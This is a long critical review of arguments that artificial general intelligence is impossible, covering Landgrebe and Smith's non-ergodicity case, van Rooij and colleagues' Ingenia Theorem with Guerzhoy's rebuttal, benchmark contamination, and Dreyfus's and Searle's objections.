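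The example explains non-ergodicity well, but it does not show that non-ergodic processes are hard to learn, because the rule of the bet never changes. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and the odds, and advise people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack this kind of regularity.

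### From the bet to training data

Low training error reliably predicts later performance only if new cases follow the training distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the situations a general intelligence has to face will never do so, however much data developers collect, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

They argue similarly that nobody could collect enough examples of conversation, because each remark depends on the ones before it and after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe. The arithmetic is right, since if each speaker had 1,000 plausible replies at every turn, ten turns would allow 10^30 conversations. But children learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, because a learner only needs to pick up the regularities.

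The argument about distributions also fails to distinguish non-ergodic processes from changing ones. A process is non-ergodic if one history is a poor guide to the others, and it is changing if its future follows a different pattern from its past. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and flips it forever. This is non-ergodic, because the flips of one coin never show the average for the bag, but nothing about the process changes.

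Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained small networks similar to language models on sequences of this kind, each produced by one coin from the bag. The networks learned to infer the sort of coin from the earlier flips. With many coins in the bag, doubling the number of flips roughly halved the avoidable part of the uncertainty about the next flip. Text from the internet is non-ergodic in the same way. The word after "Mr." may be "Dursley" in a Harry Potter book and "Wonka" in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, and a model that has seen either name once in a passage can predict which one will follow.

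Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't prevent learning if the training data include many different histories. But Riechers and colleagues studied only new sequences from the same bag. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that life keeps producing coins that were never in the bag, and their argument depends on this claim.

Even then, impossibility does not follow automatically, and Landgrebe and Smith cannot infer that the human world is unlearnable just because it is non-ergodic. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) studied learning from data that need not be ergodic or keep to a fixed distribution. He found a rule that keeps adapting to new inputs after training and succeeds on every process where any rule of that kind could. No rule that stops adapting after training has the same guarantee. However, the result assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same,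 and in human affairs it often doesn't. Hanneke also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process is learnable, so optimists cannot verify from data that the human world is learnable.

### Their replies from mathematics and physics

Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem. It states that a simple network of the form C·σ(Ax + b), if it is large enough and σ is not a polynomial, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right values of A, b and C, that it covers only a bounded range of inputs, and that it presupposes a fixed function to approximate. They are right on all three counts, so the theorem can't establish that AGI is achievable, though it doesn't count against AGI either.

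They have three objections to the simulation argument, that a computer could do whatever a brain does:

- Deutsch's principle, on which the argument relies, is a conjecture, and modern physics offers only incomplete models of nature.
- A simulation requires the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this.
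- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. It would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

The second objection is the best of the three and a strong reason to doubt that anyone will ever copy a particular brain particle by particle. But AGI would not require such an exact copy. The third objection fails. A human brain isn't a predictive model of its whole environment either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say it responds adequately to non-ergodic processes. An exact simulation, connected to the world through cameras and motors, would respond just as adequately.

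### Whether AGI needs a model of a brain

Rapaport traces the argument to a premise near the start of the book, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. He thinks most AI researchers have a less demanding goal, a machine that does what people do, whether or not it works the same way inside. Human intelligence also covers a wide range, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it.

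Simon makes the same point with hurricanes. Forecasters cannot say well in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build model hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. In the same way, it may be possible to build something with human-level intelligence even if we cannot predict every choice one person will make. Simon also mentions the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the fine variations in a human drummer's timing but still produced music.

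Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that they had never required a perfect emulation. They wrote that nobody understands how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness".

This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it still assumes that engineers have to model natural intelligence before they can build anything comparable. The third premise doesn't support that assumption. Every program is a mathematical object, but it doesn't have to be a model *of the organism* whose abilities it matches. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, and it does so without a model of a Go player's brain. They deny that it is intelligent, because it cannot solve new kinds of problem. That is fair, but the argument then depends more on novelty than on complexity.

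### How people cope with novelty

Following the philosopher Max Scheler, Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error. They think no amount of training on past data can produce this ability.

But people also learn from the past in a changing world, and they often cope badly. When nobody can forecast the day's weather, to use Simon's example, people pack suntan lotion and an umbrella and hope for the best. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters elect con men. People do not master the complex systems around them. If they cope, it is by muddling through with rules of thumb, and nobody has shown that a computer would need a full model of those systems to do the same.

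Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon had analysed was flawed, but said it was Simon's, not theirs. Their 2026 paper nevertheless relies on a very similar argument. They write that machines cannot keep up with a non-ergodic world because they depend on training data, whereas the human brain can respond adequately to it "without any preparation".

Much human skill depends on preparation. A surgeon who faces an unusual injury draws on years of training with other injuries. People sometimes improvise brilliantly, but Landgrebe and Smith do not explain how the brain does this. As materialists, they must accept that some physical process is responsible. Nobody knows how that process works, but this is not evidence that a machine could never carry out a process that served the same purpose.

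Landgrebe and Smith also sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than people. For self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not perfect either, and that the important comparison is the total number of serious accidents. His comparison fits their own definition of AGI, which requires a machine to cope only about as well as people.

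### Contaminated benchmarks

Many people reject the impossibility argument because AI systems keep improving on tests, but Landgrebe and Smith respond that the tests are unreliable. Their main worry is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. In one study they cite, researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions, and commercial models could guess what the hidden options were, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

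They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers selected from the larger SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have material flaws:

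- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Flaws like these make models look worse than they are, because the tests reject correct answers. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

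The audit's other finding does support Landgrebe and Smith. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of these, its written reasoning included memorized information about when the software's developers had introduced a feature that the tests required. Contamination therefore inflated the scores, while bad tests lowered them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

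Landgrebe and Smith then point to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that harder tasks explain part of the gap. But according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

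The higher figure is also unreliable. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so some of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones. OpenAI no longer recommends this benchmark either.

Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis. They predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed, so that developers cannot train on it or optimise for it. Their reason is that models cannot handle strings of text that were missing from their training data. But they concede that models already achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to resist contamination. Unless those tests are contaminated too, models can already handle some new material.

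### Problems nobody had solved

Contamination cannot explain a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem, because the training data could not have contained one. AI systems have now proved several famous open conjectures, and Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss these proofs in their October 2026 paper.

Their closest published answer is from 2024, when they denied that machine learning output can be genuinely creative. They argued that people are responsible for that output, just as people were responsible for building Cologne Cathedral. This may settle who deserves credit for a proof, but it does not explain how a machine that supposedly cannot go beyond its training material produced one.

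Landgrebe and Smith could draw a better answer from their theory. They could accept all the new proofs and still deny that AGI is possible, because mathematics has fixed rules and proving theorems could therefore be a task for a logic system. Success at it would not show that a machine could look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply, which are two of their own examples of what machines will never do.

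But this answer would weaken their first premise. Mathematicians are complex systems too, and machines have now done work that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to do, without anyone first modelling a mathematician. So a machine can acquire an ability that in humans comes from a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why minding children or answering hecklers is different.

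## The 2024 proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible but give no mathematical proof. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is computation, and they give a proof of a weaker claim, that nobody could feasibly learn even a poor imitation of human behaviour from examples of it. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who attempts the task under ideal conditions.

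### What makes a problem intractable

If a speaker has just two plausible choices at every word, ten words allow 2^10, or 1,024, different conversations. Nine hundred words, about six minutes of talk, allow 2^900, which is about 10^271. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so no machine could store a separate reply for each conversation.

A problem can involve a huge number of possibilities and still be tractable. There are nearly 10^1800 pairs of 900-digit numbers, but the short method of addition taught in school works for every pair. A problem is intractable only if no such method exists, and proving that is much harder than showing that the number of possibilities is large.

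Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the input. For n = 900, a method that takes n^3 steps needs 729 million of them, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. A method that takes 2^n steps would in practice never finish.

For many problems, nobody knows whether an efficient method exists. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of large sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would let us solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved this, and any argument that a problem is intractable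 because it is NP-hard depends on this belief being true.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The engineer can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each one pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, such as a question and a sensible answer. Strings of zeros and ones encode both, and a situation takes up to n of these digits. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, also involves the following:

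- D is the distribution the examples come from, meaning how likely each pair is.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that suit situation s.
- K is the length of the longest program the engineer has room to store.

The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A behaves suitably in a new situation drawn from D. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin. The engineer's method needs to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both δ and ε can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

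For example, if n is 100, 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours suit each situation, and δ and ε are both 1/n^2, then random choice is right 1% of the time. A program passes if it is right 1.01% of the time, and the method may fail to find such a program in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000.

The low standard strengthens the theorem, because an engineer who cannot meet it cannot meet a higher one. The engineer also has perfect data, a free choice of present and future learning methods, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Real engineers work with messy data from the internet. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

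### How the proof works

The proof shows that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, a source produces strings of n digits and labels each string 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does appreciably better than flipping a coin, and the task is to determine which is true.

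This sounds easy, because the two cases are so different. But labels that follow a short rule can look just like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as the output of a good cipher does. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. The rest of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations, its labels as behaviours and k as K, and run M on samples from the source.
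3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats coin-flipping, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some chance of finding a program that beats coin-flipping, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. If M succeeds in one run out of 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program beats coin-flipping, M cannot find one. Running M repeatedly would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently and almost always correctly, so M cannot exist.

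Because this procedure uses random samples and occasionally makes mistakes, the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that some problems in NP have no efficient solution, even by methods that use randomness and are allowed rare errors. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is also unproven, but complexity theorists widely believe it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people but will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". They apply this to single faculties such as language and reasoning too, because a person can use either in an unlimited range of situations. They also don't think it would help to build the faculties one at a time. If engineers could efficiently learn all the parts and efficiently put them together, they would have an efficient way to learn the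 whole.

### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a problem in step 2, where the meaning of D changes. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that is excellent at learning human behaviour might be useless on such data, and the procedure would then give wrong answers.

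The appendix to the proof avoids this by requiring M to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work only with this requirement, but the requirement makes the theorem about learning in general rather than about people. The theorem then shows that no efficient method can learn everything that efficient programs can do, which computer scientists already knew.

Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". Proofs of this type often start from artificial problems, and that would be harmless here if every case of Perfect-vs-Chance translated into a genuine case of learning from people. But the translation produces "situations" and "behaviours" that may have nothing to do with anything a person has ever done.

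Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out learning tasks that computers can learn, because none of its steps uses the fact that the examples come from people. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are the names of the objects in them, the proof would imply that nobody can feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network had learned to do that by 2012. The proof would also rule out the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

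The theorem therefore does not set a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and a low standard make the engineer's job easier, but having to cope with every possible source of data makes it harder, perhaps enormously so. The conclusion depends on this requirement. The other two premises, that thinking is computation and that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, are much safer, and a critic can accept both and still reject the conclusion.

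Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, but this point is a good reply to overconfident companies even without the theorem.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and its typical cases may be easy. For example, fitting a university's exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once is NP-hard in general. Suppose there are 100 exams, and each pair has a 50% chance of sharing a student. If any four exams all clash with one another, three slots are not enough. There are 3,921,225 groups of four exams, and each has a 1 in 64 chance of clashing in this way, so there should be about 61,000 such groups. A computer will find one almost immediately, which proves that the timetable is impossible. The hard cases are those in which the clashes form no such obvious pattern.

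A special case that people care about can be much easier than the general problem. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of whether a list of conditions can all be true together. One condition might be that Anna, Ben or Carla must come to dinner. Satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but it becomes easy if no condition involves more than two people. If Anna or Ben must come and Anna stays at home, Ben has to come, and a program can follow each forced decision to the next. With three names in a condition, Anna's absence still leaves a choice between Ben and Carla, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each such choice.

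Human behaviour is also a special case, and it has a lot of structure. Sentences mostly follow a grammar, and chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learner can exploit this structure if it has a suitable *inductive bias*, meaning a built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more readily than others. For example, the network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears.

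None of this shows that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is. Some hidden complexity could make it impossible to learn efficiently, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it does.

Later work by Hirahara makes it even harder to draw conclusions about typical data from NP-hardness. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima show that strong learning algorithms would exist in a hypothetical world where NP problems are hard on average but there are no one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The assumption behind the Ingenia Theorem would also hold in that world, so it is not enough on its own to make typical learning problems hard.

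### The defence and the later replies

One possible defence is that the source in step 2 is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently, just as people produce their behaviour in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and colleagues consider this condition important, but it excludes too little. It still allows gibberish that no person would utter and the output of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble text in a way that is practically impossible to reverse.

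A more promising defence appeals to the generality of human intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues describe people as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems. If that were literally true, human behaviour might include every learning problem, and D would be nearly arbitrary after all. But people cannot solve Perfect-vs-Chance either. Someone shown a million strings labelled by a good cipher would not find the rule, so a machine could also fail to find it and still have human-level intelligence.

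Children also present a difficulty for the theorem. They learn to talk and behave like other people, in large part from other people's behaviour. If thinking is computation, a child's way of learning is one of the methods available to Dr. Ingenia. Children do have more to go on than a list of examples, because evolution has given them brains that suit the task and they can ask questions and try things out. But a brain that suits the task is an inductive bias, and the theorem is supposed to hold whatever bias the engineer's method has.

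In an early report on a presentation of the result by van Rooij, Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, wrote that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Taken alone, this wording suggests that engineers might avoid the intractability by making such assumptions. The published theorem leaves less room for that, because it covers any class of programs that can express ordinary neural networks.

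Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest presented the theorem as an established result the same year in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without discussing his objection. They wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They were more careful in a footnote to the preprint, where they allowed that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" but not in general.

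That concession makes Van Rooij and Guest's position harder to test, because when a critic points to a success, they can always reply that the task was well circumscribed. They would need to specify how wide a range of tasks a machine must handle before its success counts as general. Open-ended conversation seems a good candidate for such a test, since the original paper included language among the intractable faculties.

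Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Evolution has had about 10^17 seconds, far too few to search through 10^271 possibilities one by one.

This is a good argument against the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level intelligence. It does not directly refute the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not work by learning from examples of human behaviour. However, van Rooij and colleagues also claim more broadly that remaking human-level minds is intractable, and the argument counts against that claim.

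### What the success of language models shows

No AI system could refute the general version of the theorem, because even a model that had learned human behaviour perfectly would not have learned every possible distribution.

The success of language models counts against the way van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem. They maintain that real AI systems fail to do even slightly better than chance, which is the low standard the theorem sets. Someone who answered questions by hitting keys at random would almost never write anything sensible. Language models answer most ordinary questions sensibly, so they do far better than chance in the situations people usually give them.

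Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI systems seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. Such tests do expose many errors, but the theorem's standard allows an enormous number. In the example with 1,000 behaviours, a program that was wrong 98% of the time would easily meet that standard.

A better reply in defence of the proof is that performance cannot keep up as situations become more complex. The theorem does concern growth, and success at one size does not guarantee success at larger ones. But the theorem does not give the size at which the difficulty starts to matter. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps for a situation of size n is intractable by definition, yet for n = 10,000 it takes only 1,024 steps. A method that takes n^3 steps counts as efficient but needs a trillion steps at that size. People only deal with situations of limited size, so a machine could match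 them in all of those and still fail on larger ones that no person will ever face.

Language models do fail in ways that matter for general intelligence. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes research in which trained models answered new questions perfectly when the questions came from the training distribution, but did no better than chance on questions from a different distribution. This fits Landgrebe and Smith's worry that training data cannot represent an open world. But the Ingenia Theorem does not predict this failure, because the test situations in AI-by-Learning come from the same distribution as the examples, and the models answered perfectly under that condition.

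Some recent progress also falls outside the theorem because it did not come from imitating people. Developers now train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. This training uses the results of those checks instead of samples of human behaviour. Its goal is also different, because a correct program does not have to resemble one a person would write. A machine might reach human-level ability in many fields without being human-like.

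Recent results generally fit the view that practical problems are usually easier than the worst cases. In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* observed that AI and other advances were delivering most of the benefits people had hoped for from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remained unbroken. Programs can exploit some structure in most practical problems, but cryptographers try to design codes without any.

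### What a repaired proof would need

A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn requires a mathematical definition of that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues describe it, which they call D, only as the behaviours people may display in various situations. This description is too informal for a proof, which cannot reduce one problem to another that has no exact definition.

A repaired proof would also need a large family of distributions that are all recognisably human, and would have to show that no efficient method can learn them all. One distribution is not enough, because NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows over infinitely many cases. For any fixed distribution, if a suitable program exists, so does an efficient method, which ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows what the program is, but NP-hardness does not take that into account.

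Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages. With a one-time pad, for example, the sender disguises a message using a secret list of random numbers that is never reused. No learner could predict the disguised message without the pad, but neither could another person, so this failure would not make a machine less intelligent than people.

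Other algorithms may be impossible to learn from data that contain only the inputs and final answers, but may be easy to learn if the data also include the person's working or the published instructions the person followed. Guerzhoy suspects that when people carry out an algorithm complicated enough to be hard to reverse, code for it probably already exists. The proof would have to identify something people do that general intelligence requires and that stays hard to learn even from a full record of how they do it.

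Finally, the proof would have to rule out every inductive bias that might suit human behaviour, including biases nobody has thought of. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a bias good enough for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

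## Dreyfus and later arguments from the body, common sense and meaning

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers could not feasibly produce human-like behaviour by training a machine on examples. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked an older plan, in which programmers would write down the rules of intelligent behaviour. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked on computers, had hired him to assess its AI programme under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

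Dreyfus thought that most areas of AI had succeeded quickly at simple tasks and then stagnated. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in a decade, but programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right meaning of a word.

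### Four assumptions about the mind

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the researchers' optimism to four assumptions:

1. **Biological:** at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain works through something like on/off switches.
2. **Psychological:** the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
3. **Epistemological:** people could express everything they understand in formal logic.
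4. **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each independent of the others, so programmers could give them to a computer one at a time.

He thought neuroscience had already undermined the first, because the connections between neurons combine signals by degrees. Against the second, he pointed out that a process can conform to rules without using them. A computer might need centuries to solve the equations that describe a chemical solution settling into equilibrium, but the solution settles in moments without doing those calculations. Similarly, a scientist might describe a skill in rules that play no part in producing it.

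Common sense is relevant to the fourth assumption. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past performance. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might be relevant would never finish, and one that worked from a fixed list would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus thought people manage without a list because they experience things as already connected and meaningful in light of their needs and activities.

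### Skill and the body

Dreyfus mentioned the importance of the body only in a footnote in 1965, but by 1972 he had given it a chapter. He observed that learner drivers follow rules slowly and awkwardly until, at some point, the body takes over. He thought the driver had then acquired a readiness to respond that also worked in situations the rules had never covered, and was not merely following the rules unconsciously.

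Dreyfus thought perception was also a skill of this kind. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes of neither. You expected water, and you cannot make sense of what is in your mouth until you find the right expectation. Once you recognise it as milk, you can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus argued that a computer would have to work the other way, building up the whole from separately defined details.

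None of this was meant to show that AGI is impossible in principle. Dreyfus saw no reason why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like ours. He had also conceded in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, though nobody knew the equations needed and solving them would take far too long.

### How the forecasts turned out

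The 1965 paper divided intelligent activity into four areas and made a forecast for each, so it is possible to check them.

| Area | Examples | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Mazes, word-by-word dictionaries | Programmable | Right |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, elementary logic | Programmable | Right |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent | Wrong |
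| Informal activity | Everyday language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Beyond any digital computer | Right about hand-written rules, wrong about computers |

Dreyfus was right about rules for informal activity, and his reason was sound. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied. Mitchell (2021) explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that these systems often failed in new situations because the specialists relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules.

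Dreyfus was wrong about chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied on the sort of search through possible moves that Dreyfus had expected to hit fundamental limits. Simon's prediction about chess came true thirty years late, and his prediction about theorems took even longer. Dreyfus did suggest that a chess player who could use a machine to count out the alternatives would be formidable, and strong players later competed this way.

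Dreyfus's own defeat by a computer is the best-known episode, and people have embellished it. In 1967 he lost a game at MIT to Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. According to the anthropology blog CASTAC, he had believed that a computer could not beat even a child. Greenblatt, quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, recalled him saying that computers would never be any good at chess. In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus claimed only that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess", and the child he mentioned was the one who beat Simon's program. His claim about amateur chess may already have been out of date, since Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* reports that a program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962. He did also write that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot".

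The game proved little, because a program that could beat a weak chess player was no closer to understanding a riddle. *What Computers Can't Do* describes Dreyfus, its author, as a rank amateur, according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017). Simon called the match "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", according to Chessprogramming Wiki.

### Systems that learn from examples

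Dreyfus directed his arguments at what he called heuristic programs, which follow rules of thumb chosen by a programmer. He considered whether the brain might be a large array of randomly connected neurons, and remarked that a program simulating such a network would be "in no sense a heuristic program". Much of his criticism therefore does not apply to today's neural networks. Developers do not give a language model rules for deciding what matters in a conversation, so they do not have to believe that anyone could state such rules.

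One of Dreyfus's arguments against programming computers to understand language was that a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that had to settle each word's meaning before moving on would therefore be stuck in a circle. Language models avoid this because they don't have to settle any meanings at the start. They represent each word as a list of numbers and adjust that list at every layer of the network, based on the words before it. The list for "bank", for example, starts out ambiguous and shifts towards rivers or money over many layers. Dreyfus said people do something similar, leaving meanings vague and making them only as definite as the task requires. He thought a machine would have to be non-digital to work like this, but ordinary digital chips were enough.

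His point about relevance has held up better. He argued that solving a problem requires telling the essential from the inessential, and that no program could do this unless a programmer had drawn the distinction for it. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. In 2025 all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

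That is a real weakness, and Dreyfus would have expected one like it, but he predicted a barrier and this is a matter of degree. The models of 2025, which developers have since replaced, solved many problems of this sort, and children sometimes make the same mistake of subtracting the five small kiwis.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus also questioned what counts as progress. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in 1965 that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that narrow AI and human intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress towards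 human intelligence.

This is the oldest objection to the stage model's claim that narrow AI leads to AGI. Mitchell listed that claim first among four fallacies that she blamed for overconfidence about AI. She gave three examples of systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She agreed with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense.

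With hindsight, GPT-3 does not belong on that list. Getting better at chess did not make Deep Blue better at anything else. But when developers gave language models more text and computing power, the models improved at translation, programming, arithmetic and answering questions, even though their basic training task was still to predict the next word. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and its successors can do a wider range of tasks. If generality means breadth, it was fair to call GPT-3 a step towards it.

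The first-step fallacy is still a fallacy, because a system can become broader every year and still stop well short of human breadth. Dreyfus's climber got closer to the moon by climbing a tree, but had no way to continue past the top. To make the objection today, a critic should name an ability that AGI needs and that does not improve as the models do. Learning in unfamiliar settings is the leading candidate, and Chollet's ARC tests try to measure it. Without such a candidate, a critic could say "that is only a first step" about any progress, including progress that eventually leads to AGI.

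### Searle's room and the robot reply

Dreyfus made claims about what computers could do, so progress in AI could prove him wrong. No improvement in AI can refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because Searle assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers and denies only that he understands Chinese.

Critics have mostly tried to locate the understanding in something other than the man. One reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, like a single region of a brain. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know what the symbols meant. Searle's answer assumes that the man would notice if the system understood Chinese, which critics deny.

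Another reply is to put the computer in a robot, with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle disagreed that a body would supply what programs lack. The camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and he would not know that they came from a camera.

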